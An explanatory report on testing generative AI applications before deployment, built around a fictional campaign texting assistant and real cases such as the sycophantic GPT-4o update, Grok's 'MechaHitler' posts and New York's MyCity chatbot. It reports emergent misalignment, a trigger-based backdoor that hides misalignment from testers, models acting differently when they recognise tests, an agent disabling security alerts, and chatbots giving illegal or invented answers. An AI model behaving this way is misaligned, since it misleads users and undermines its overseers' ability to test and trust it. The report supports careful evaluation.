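# Testing generative AI before use, by organisations that did not build it

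## What does it mean to test a generative AI system you did not build?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. The systems that write text run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of text to predict how a passage continues. Only a few companies train the leading models, but far more organisations use them, including courts, city governments, retailers and political campaigns. Many of these present a model's output to the public under their own name. For such an organisation, testing means finding out before launch how often, and on what kinds of question, the system gives answers that the organisation could not defend. The organisation has to do this without access to the model's internal workings, and usually without a researcher on staff.

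### Who builds what, and who can see it

The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the underlying model. A vendor builds a product on a developer's model and sells it to others. The deploying organisation puts the system to use under its own name and did not train the model. The public uses the application, which is the model together with its instructions, documents, filters and interface. One company can hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes OpenAI as a research lab, a supplier of models and the operator of a chatbot.

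*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model, roughly the vendor in this report, while the EU's AI Act uses it for the body that puts the system to use. A contract clause about "the deployer" may therefore bind either the vendor or its customer, depending on which definition the contract follows.

What each party can see and change differs a good deal, though the details depend on the contract:

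| | Can usually see | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model and its test results, but little of any particular use | The model and the terms of use |
| Vendor | Its own instructions, filters and software; the model only through its answers | Everything in the product except the model's internals |
| Deploying organisation that buys a product | Its own documents and the finished answers | Its documents, and whatever settings the vendor offers |
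| Deploying organisation that builds its own application | Everything except the model's internals | Instructions, documents, filters and the choice of model |

A developer has some idea of how its model fails but does not know how a campaign or a court will use it, while the campaign or court knows its own use but not how the model fails. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why warnings do not get passed down the supply chain. Firms keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a firm may not have noticed the risk it created; and some risks arise only when components from different firms are combined. A better contract could help with commercial secrecy but not with risks that nobody has noticed. To find those, somebody has to test the assembled application.

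*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical support chatbot for a company's employees. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the model writes a reply to fit that classification. As a result, a passing moment of stress leads to a formal report. A firm that checked only its own component would probably not have foreseen this.

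An organisation that builds its own application writes the instructions, picks the documents and sends questions to the model through an API, the interface that software uses to reach it. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, is one example. A campaign that buys a texting tool gets something closer to a finished product. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) describes an agent that comes "loaded with campaign-approved material".

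The difference matters most when a test goes badly. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, separates output testing, which judges only the application's answers, from component testing, which examines the steps inside. An application can fetch irrelevant documents and still give a correct answer by luck, and output testing alone would count that as a success. A builder can run both kinds of test and fix the problems it finds, while a buyer can usually run only output tests and has to ask the vendor for fixes. But the builder also has more work to do, because no one else has tested that particular combination of parts.

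### How an answer comes about

Suppose a voter texts an assistant about a candidate, "does she want to raise bus fares". Ordinary software receives the message. A guardrail, a filter that blocks or changes a question or an answer, may stop it there. If it doesn't, the software performs retrieval, which means it searches a chosen set of documents, such as the candidate's position papers, and fetches the passages that seem closest to the question. It then assembles one long text for the model. This text starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message, such as a rule to keep answers short. The retrieved passages, the earlier messages of the conversation and the new question follow.

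The voter's seven words may be a small part of the text the model receives. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats the assembly of this text as a separate layer between the surrounding software and the model, and locates many faults where one layer passes information to the next. A formatting error in the ordinary software, for example, can garble the assembled text and lead the model to produce an odd answer.

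The model uses that text to compute a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) explains that the pick is random, weighted by the probabilities, so it is not always the most likely word. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely words come up. Suppose, for illustration, that after "She voted against the" the word "increase" has a probability of 80 per cent and "budget" 15 per cent. Most voters will read that she voted against the increase, but about one in seven will read that she voted against the budget, and the rest of that answer will build on it. No step in this process checks the sentence against the candidate's record. Retrieved passages make the right word more likely, and a guardrail may catch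 some errors afterwards.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Random draws make variation normal. After the American midterm elections of November 2026, Princeton researchers sent political questions through the ChatGPT accounts of 167 volunteers, four times each: twice with the product's memory of the user switched on and twice with it off. ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, they write in CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). The duplicates were there for a purpose. Without knowing how far two identical requests drift apart, the researchers could not have told whether memory made any difference. (It did, slightly.)

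Most such variation is in phrasing and is harmless, but changes in substance can cause harm. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 questions to five models, ten times each, and checked whether the ten answers agreed in meaning. They agreed for 97.4 per cent of the questions on the most consistent model and 89.6 per cent on the least consistent. One of the exceptions was a question about whether HTTPS, the encrypted connection used by most websites, makes a site safe. In one run, Claude 4.7 answered that HTTPS guarantees encryption and a check on the site's domain. In another, it answered that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored high for quality, so a tester who asked only once would have passed either one.

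Variation between runs matters more for some measurements than for others. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) had a model recommend a party to each of 6,022 survey respondents, then repeated the exercise. The party was the same in 85 per cent of cases, and the overall split between parties hardly changed. The researchers saw no cause for concern, which is reasonable for a study of whether the model favours certain parties overall. But around 900 people would have received a different recommendation the second time, which matters to an organisation that will use the model to answer individuals.

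A tester can measure a model's consistency without special tools. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* asks a model the same question, with two possible answers, repeatedly. It defines consistency as the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of runs that give one of the two answers. The result is 1 when all runs agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. For example, seven "yes" answers out of nine give 0.78.

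Answers often vary even with the temperature set to zero, which makes the software always take the likeliest word. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) found irregular changes in answers to repeated election questions at temperature zero, even on models without web access, and its authors could not fully explain them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering study published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, identified one cause of such variation. Its author sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 fragments of text. They first differed on the physicist's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

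The cause was server traffic, which affects how many requests the server processes in one batch. The batch size changes the order in which the chips add up numbers, and the order changes the rounding. When two words have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Thinking Machines removed the effect by rewriting the calculations, which made them somewhat slower, but a customer who uses a model through someone else's servers can't control whether this is done.

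Small changes to a question can also lower accuracy. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typing errors and stray spaces to standard test questions, or reworded them, while checking that the correct answer stayed the same. On six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging change to individual words or spacing lowered accuracy by an average of about 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. Rewording lowered it by 0.4 points for Claude and 5.7 for GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced both, GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, and each version was run only once, so the figures include some chance variation. Multiple-choice results also may not carry over fully to conversation. Still, people who text a campaign from a phone often make typing errors, so a test that contains only well-formed questions will probably overstate how well the application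 performs.

### Three activities that people call testing

Testing a model in general means running it on standard sets of questions, called benchmarks, to measure abilities such as reasoning or factual knowledge. Developers and researchers do this constantly, and their results help with choosing a model. Testing an application for one use means asking the assembled system the questions its users will ask, and judging the answers by the standards of the organisation responsible for them. Checking each output before it goes out is closer to editing. A reviewer may stop a bad answer this way, but learns little about how the system will handle the next question unless someone counts the bad answers.

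Organisations easily mistake a good benchmark score for evidence about their own application. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 examples of strong test results that did not carry over into practice. Code-writing systems with high scores left security holes in nearly 40 per cent of their solutions. A widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis, which is not generative AI, missed 67 per cent of cases after performing well in internal validation. The paper collects only examples of this problem, so it shows that the problem occurs but gives little indication of how common it is.

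Practitioners also seem to have concluded that an application needs testing separately from its underlying model. A pilot in Singapore paired 17 organisations that had generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks except to look for offensive or unsafe content. The foundation gives two reasons for testing the application separately. The first is that tolerance for error depends on context, so a hospital can accept far less fabrication (false content presented as fact) than an internal helpdesk can. The second is that every database and filter around the model is one more thing that can fail. In 12 of the 17 applications, a person also took part in the workflow, so organisations evidently combine testing before use with checks during use.

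Testing a generative AI application also differs from testing ordinary software, where a given input has one expected output and a program can compare the two. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) both explain that this comparison fails because many differently worded answers can be right. The latter adds that which answers are good enough depends on the users' goals and on how much risk the organisation will accept. A campaign, for example, can more easily hire someone to run the test questions than someone to decide what its candidate would be willing to have said.

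### What happens to the output

The risk depends heavily on how much human review the model's output gets before it reaches the public. When staff ask for a draft speech or press release and then edit it, someone who knows the subject is supposed to read every word. Staff can also review bulk copy before it goes out, such as a fundraising email in several hundred versions, but they may get through only a sample, and one bad version can reach thousands of people. A live conversation with a voter leaves no time for review. One vendor of texting software promises replies within 30 seconds, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). The campaign also cannot know in advance what the voter will write to the model.

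Developers' rules for campaigns are similar. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) report in *AI Election Policy* that OpenAI supports campaign work directed by people but prohibits mass-produced campaign content and its automated distribution, and that Anthropic prohibits automated campaign messaging. The paper does not examine how well either company enforces these rules. A campaign that wants a system for live conversation should find out which model its vendor uses, and on what terms, before testing it.

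### An invented campaign

The rest of this report uses a fictional example. A small campaign wants an assistant that answers voters by text message. It buys one from a vendor, and we assume the model's terms allow this use. The campaign can supply position papers and voting information and edit some of the instructions, but it cannot inspect the model. Its few staff all have other work, and it expects 35,000 conversations before election day.

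Although that number is large for the staff, it is ordinary for the software, since CBS News reports that such agents can hold thousands of conversations in a day. Many of the exchanges will be short, but one vendor estimates in KERA News that 10 to 20 per cent of the people who reply continue for ten texts or more. Here that would mean 3,500 to 7,000 long conversations, each with several chances for the software to make a mistake.

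A company with doubts about a test result can delay its launch by a month. The campaign can't move election day, so each week of testing leaves one less week for the assistant to answer voters. But if one conversation in a hundred contains a false statement about where or when to vote, 350 voters will be misinformed.

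## Why are developers surprised by what their own models produce?

Neither the campaign in the example nor its vendor trained the model behind the assistant, but even the model's developer cannot reliably predict how it will answer a voter. Developers can predict a good deal about how well a model will do on average, sometimes before training it. They can predict far less about which particular tasks it will manage, and very little about the words it will produce in reply to a message nobody has sent yet. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described this contrast when the largest models were much weaker than today's. Later surprises came from sources the paper hardly covers, above all the training and instructions that developers add after the initial training.

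### What developers can predict

During pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers track a number called loss. It is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next, and low when it gave a high one. Loss falls very regularly as developers add training text, computing power and parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model. In a simple form, the relationship between the loss *L* and the number of parameters *N* is

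*L*(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^*α*, where *c* is a positive constant and *α* is negative.

Every tenfold increase in *N* therefore multiplies the loss by the same factor. If *α* were −0.1, for example, ten times the parameters would cut the loss by about a fifth. Researchers call such relationships scaling laws. Ganguli and colleagues report that these laws hold across several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations, provided that the three ingredients grow together. A developer can therefore train a few small models, extend the line, and estimate the cost and loss of a large one. They argue that this predictability made large investments easier to justify, and so sped up the release of models whose detailed behaviour nobody could foresee.

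Loss is an average over a huge variety of text, and any single task makes up a tiny part of that text. The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the conditions on a particular day.

Ganguli and colleagues list four features of large generative models. General performance improves smoothly with scale, but specific abilities can appear abruptly. Inputs are open-ended: users can ask about anything, and some abilities stay unknown until somebody happens to ask. Outputs are open-ended too, so even the answer to a fixed question can be hard to predict.

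### Abilities that appeared without warning

Addition is a well-known example of an ability that appears abruptly as models get larger. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit sums right less than 1 per cent of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8 per cent of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80 per cent of the time. DeepMind's Gopher made a similar jump on a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, while the version with 280 billion scored 60 per cent.

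Someone who had tested only the small versions would have concluded that these models can't add. Missing an ability matters more when it could do harm, and the researchers ran an experiment to show how such an ability might go unnoticed. They chose predicting reoffending, a task they believe language models should not perform at all. The data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and included their scores from COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates the risk of a new offence. The researchers gave the models 50 worked examples, then a short description of a defendant, and asked whether this person would commit another crime within two years.

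The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, predicted reoffending correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS. Both systems had a higher rate of false positives (people wrongly predicted to reoffend) for Black defendants than for white defendants. The rate was 1.92 times as high with COMPAS. With the language model, it was 1.5 times as high when the description left out race and 2.21 times as high when it included race. With race included, the model still wrongly flagged a smaller share of both groups than COMPAS did. The researchers warn that the data contain measurement errors and that other definitions of fairness could give a different picture. Nobody had built the model to predict crime, and without this experiment its developer might not have learned that it could do so about as well as COMPAS and with a similar bias.

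AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, used a version of GPT-3 adapted for fantasy role-playing, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject. Its makers had intended a narrow product but had given the public access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do. Similarly, a campaign's assistant may be instructed to discuss only the candidate's positions, but the underlying model can also write about medicine, tax law or the opponent's marriage, and only instructions and guardrails prevent this.

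As an example of open-ended output, the paper describes a conversation in which somebody asked an assistant to say something offensive. The assistant instead listed offences by other AI systems and made up some of the details. When the person asked whether the examples were correct, it gave misleading answers and questioned the person's authority. The researchers also measured toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. They took 1,000 pieces of text from the internet, half of them toxic, drew 25 responses to each from models of different sizes, and scored the results with an automatic detector. Toxicity rose smoothly with model size. Developers now train models heavily to suppress such language, so the trend probably doesn't describe current products, but it shows that a model's behaviour can get worse as its loss falls.

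### Were the jumps real?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of the sudden jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, which is a simplification, the chance that the whole answer is right is *p*^5. As *p* rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, that chance rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. A researcher who gives credit only for perfect answers will see almost no progress for a long time and then a steep climb, although the model has improved steadily.

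The paper tested this explanation on models of the GPT-3 family. When the researchers scored the models' answers to arithmetic problems by counting wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect result, the jump became a smooth curve. Even the smallest models scored above chance under the strict scoring when the researchers used many more test questions. Their earlier zeros had come partly from tests too short to detect a rare success. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, over 92 per cent of the sudden abilities that others had reported appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The researchers also produced artificial "sudden abilities" in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

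Others have defended the claim that the jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that some of the smooth scores do not measure the ability being tested. One example is the Brier score, which on a multiple-choice question adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer. If the right answers are spread evenly across four options, a model that always puts its full confidence in option A averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25 per cent averages 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores better, yet neither has learned anything about the questions. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the defenders found that certain abilities appear once pretraining loss falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains even when smooth scores are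 used. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still presents the suddenness as contested.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported jumps were products of the analysis, not that real jumps are impossible. Their argument seems convincing for arithmetic, and it helps developers who want to forecast the next model. It helps much less with predicting one specific output. A voter who asks where to vote needs the street number, the street, the town, the opening time and the closing time. An answer with four of these right can still send someone to the wrong building, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters here. If each of the five details is right 95 per cent of the time, again assuming independent errors, the complete answer is right only 77 per cent of the time.

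Even a perfect forecast of that 77 per cent would not identify which voters will get the bad answers. The dispute also concerns only the abilities that appear abruptly, and does not address open-ended inputs and outputs. Those are the larger problem for an organisation that deploys one finished model and does not care how a smaller one would have performed.

### The flattering update of April 2025

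After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it a useful assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes responses to many requests, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. How much weight each signal gets relative to the others shapes the model's behaviour, and the right balance is difficult to find.

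On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release. The update generally did well on the company's standard sets of test questions, including those on behaviour. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Staff who know the intended behaviour well had also spent time talking with the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. People at the company had been discussing that risk for a while, but no test in the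 release process measured it.

OpenAI then chose good numbers over a vague unease among experienced people, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early diagnosis of the sycophancy in GPT-4o was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but caused the problem when combined. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

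The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured whether users liked the model's answers, which training had already partly rewarded. A flattering model will do well on both. Any organisation that judges a chatbot by user ratings runs the same risk, and a campaign perhaps more than most, since an assistant that agrees with every voter will be popular until voters compare messages and find that it has agreed with opposing views. The account is OpenAI's own, and it is cautious about causes. But OpenAI had far more testers and test users than any campaign has, and its measurements still did not show something that its staff had noticed before launch.

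OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the measurements look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to announce subtle updates as well as large ones. It had expected this update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance. Unannounced changes are inconvenient for outside testers whose results depend on a particular version.

### Emergent misalignment

Sometimes training a model on one narrow subject changes its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, with answers containing code whose security holes were not mentioned. When the researchers asked the model for philosophical thoughts, its reply included the sentence "Humans should be enslaved by AI" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025).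 On eight selected open-ended questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and the original GPT-4o almost never did.

In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy on nearly the same insecure code, but with requests saying that the user needed it for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misalignment then largely disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it. The effect seems to depend on what the answers imply about the character of whoever would give them.

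The team found the effect by chance. Before publication, they surveyed AI safety researchers to see whether others would have expected it, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Owain Evans, who led the work, reported that those researchers found the actual results highly surprising when they saw them in a list of possible outcomes. The Decoder also reports that the team trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the user's text. The model became strongly misaligned when the trigger was present but otherwise behaved normally, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

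Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with other material in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of bad advice produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of good advice did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that began with robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice, and a person checking the training data is more likely to miss subtle errors.

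Wang and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity before and after the training. They found a recurring pattern, or feature, that they link to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. This suggests that the model had already learned to imitate unpleasant characters during pretraining, and that training on bad advice led it to act like one of them. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking a set of such patterns during fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, which supports this idea. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions explanations that treat models like people, and looks for the cause in how the training data relate to what the model had already learned.

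Published rates of misalignment vary with the model, the data and the questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) put 168 questions, eight times each, to models narrowly trained in medicine, finance or sports, and got misaligned answers in 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of cases respectively. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to correct the models almost at once, but much of that correction depended on the length of the responses in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again.

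Most of the experiments used answers that researchers had deliberately made bad. When Wang and colleagues trained models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. A vendor that fine-tunes a model on old campaign texts is therefore unlikely to make it broadly misaligned. The fine-tuning may still change how the model behaves on subjects that those texts never mention, and a test limited to campaign messages would not detect that change.

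Prediction has improved only a little since the discovery. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) collected more than 5,000 questions about whether a model would develop a particular fault after training on a particular set of data. Leading models were not good at answering them on their own. A method that splits the forecast into smaller steps did significantly better than chance. This is useful progress, but a developer could not base a promise to its customers on it.

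### A few lines of instructions

A model's behaviour can also change without new training. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted praise of Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later, xAI blamed a software update, active for about 16 hours, that had added outdated instructions to the text the model received with each request. The company said the underlying model was not at fault.

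xAI's staff experimented with the instructions to find out which ones had caused the posts, and named three. One instruction was to tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct. Another was to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the response, and the third was to reply just like a human and keep it engaging. The company concluded that these lines had led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its other principles, and to reinforce whatever users had already written in a thread, including hate speech.

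If xAI's own diagnosis is right, the effect of the instructions depended on the posts that came before. In a friendly thread, "reflect the tone" produces a friendly reply, so a tester who used only friendly threads would have approved the change. This matters to campaigns because instructions are one of the few things the buyer of an assistant can often edit. Most campaign staff would think it sensible to ask the assistant to match the voter's tone, but it could then reply angrily to a furious voter.

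### What developers' own tests miss

Developers test their models much more than in 2022, but they still do not claim to cover everything. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* states that it is impossible to put a model in every situation it might meet. The company therefore relies on fixed sets of tests, observation of real use, and other AI systems that search for failures. A fixed test usually starts from a known failure, and users find the others. In one case, a person at OpenAI told an AI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled the alerts. The instruction was ordinary, and a tester would have needed some imagination to foresee that reading. Other failures are so rare that even a large test may contain none.

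Recent models also often recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. According to OpenAI, newer models are better at spotting artificial data, inconsistent replies from simulated software, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a certain behaviour. A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look fake to the next. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43 per cent of Anthropic's automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked signs that the model recognised the test to a choice it made, up from 35 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

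Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports an OpenAI study that compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although one would expect models to behave better when they detect a test. The difference seems to have depended on what the model thought the test was for. Models respected the warning in 61 per cent of the attempts in which they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 23 per cent of those in which they thought it was testing whether they could resist malicious instructions. The test and the real work were only approximately matched, and the study covered only six models. Still, models that scored higher in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the results were useful for comparing models even though they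 were poor estimates of how often each would fail.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people catch a misbehaving system are weakening. The accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected, and that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. Most of this work concerns agents that use software tools to carry out long tasks. An assistant that answers short text messages, by contrast, gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, particularly if the testers write the way voters do.

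## Why are experienced users and deploying organisations surprised as well?

An organisation that deploys a model usually knows its subject far better than the model's developer. New York City employs people who know its business rules, and the Washington Post employs the editors of the articles that its software summarises. Both still released systems that got those rules and articles wrong. Experienced users misjudge generative AI partly because they judge it from a few good answers, as they would a person. But some failures surprised only the public. The Post's testers, for example, had found the problem before launch, and the company released the product anyway.

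### New York City's MyCity chatbot

On 16 October 2023, Mayor Eric Adams presented a chatbot that would answer questions about starting and running a business in New York. The city's Office of Technology & Innovation (OTI) led the project. According to OTI's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2024), the chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through Microsoft's cloud service, and a contractor called Nuvalence implemented it. The bot drew on more than 2,000 web pages from the city's Department of Small Business Services. Government Technology's *NYC Releases AI Action Plan, Business-Focused AI Chatbot* (2023) reported that the city launched it as a beta, an unfinished version open to the public, and warned users to verify the answers.

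Five months later, The Markup's *NYC's AI chatbot tells businesses to break the law* (2024) showed how wrong those answers could be. The bot told reporters that employers could take workers' tips, which is illegal. It also said that a restaurant could refuse cash, although a 2020 city law requires businesses to accept it. It said that landlords did not have to take tenants who pay with housing vouchers, a form of government rent support. Refusing these tenants is illegal discrimination in New York, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord's family lives. When a housing lawyer then tried the bot herself, it told her that landlords could lock tenants out and charge any rent they liked.

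The answers also varied. The chatbot correctly told one reporter that landlords must accept vouchers, but when ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question, it gave them all the wrong answer. A tester who took agreement between runs as a sign of accuracy would have trusted that wrong answer.

The city kept the bot online. Adams argued that finding faults in use is how technology develops, and his chief adviser compared the bot to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that improved with time. An OTI spokesperson told Engadget that the site was a clearly marked pilot and had already given thousands of people accurate answers (*NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, 2024). The city also strengthened its disclaimer to tell visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the bot whether it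 could be used for professional business advice, it said yes (*Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*). Days later, *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the bot's answers allowed an employer to fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and a restaurant to serve cheese that a rat had bitten.

The disclaimers were a weak defence because the city had advertised the bot as a source of trusted information on complying with its rules. A business owner who has to check every answer against the original web pages saves little time by using the bot.

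In the summer of 2024, OTI replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. The city's technology chief, Matthew Fraser, told the city council that his staff had reviewed every instance of someone asking one of the questions in the press reports, and had found very few errors beyond the reported cases, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). Even if that is true, it may be weak evidence of the bot's accuracy, because few business owners may have asked those questions.

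Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" in early 2026 and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) adds that building its foundations alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and that its maintenance costs were unclear. The city had taken the bot down by 4 February 2026.

### What testing came before the launch?

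The public record contains very little about this. At the launch event, Fraser said that the city had "used the business community to make sure that it was right", but he did not explain how (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2023). The city's register of algorithmic tools lists the chatbot but has no field for testing. When a council member asked in October 2024 what testing had preceded the launch, the OTI official at the hearing, who did not run the chatbot himself, said he would have to ask his colleagues (citymeetings.nyc, *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*, 2024).

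The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected auditor, got slightly further. The Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) recommended red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The office replied that it already did this and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The auditors could not tell from the summary whether anyone had tested for inaccurate or inconsistent answers, or how often testing took place. The summary is some evidence that the bot was tested, but the city has not shown which questions it asked, how many answers were wrong, or whether the 2023 test took place before the launch.

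More is known about OTI's later measurements of the bot, which show how much a score depends on what is counted. OTI claimed 95 to 99 per cent accuracy. The Comptroller objected that OTI had divided by the number of questions it had recorded, not the larger number users had asked. Dividing by the larger number gave 84.8 to 92.7 per cent for August 2025. OTI had also left out answers it classed as having "room for improvement".

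The two sides also disagreed about user ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The Comptroller reported that 71 per cent of the ratings were negative, while OTI reported that negative feedback came to about 2.25 per cent of all responses, which is roughly 50 divided by 2,200. OTI's figure in effect counts unrated answers as satisfactory, and the Comptroller's is based on only the 3 per cent of answers that users rated. Neither figure is a failure rate, because measuring that would require someone to judge a fair sample of answers against written rules.

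OTI said in its reply to the New York City Comptroller (2025) that it reviewed answers every week. Its August report listed no inconsistent responses. But when the auditors asked twice whether a restaurant could put out its trash five feet from the property line, the bot first replied that it had no information and then gave a detailed answer. A weekly review of users' questions can easily miss this kind of fault, because few users ask the same thing twice.

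### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review a computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte delivered its 440,000 Australian dollar report in July 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*, the press revealed in August that the report cited academic works that do not exist. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had identified the references as a model's fabrications.

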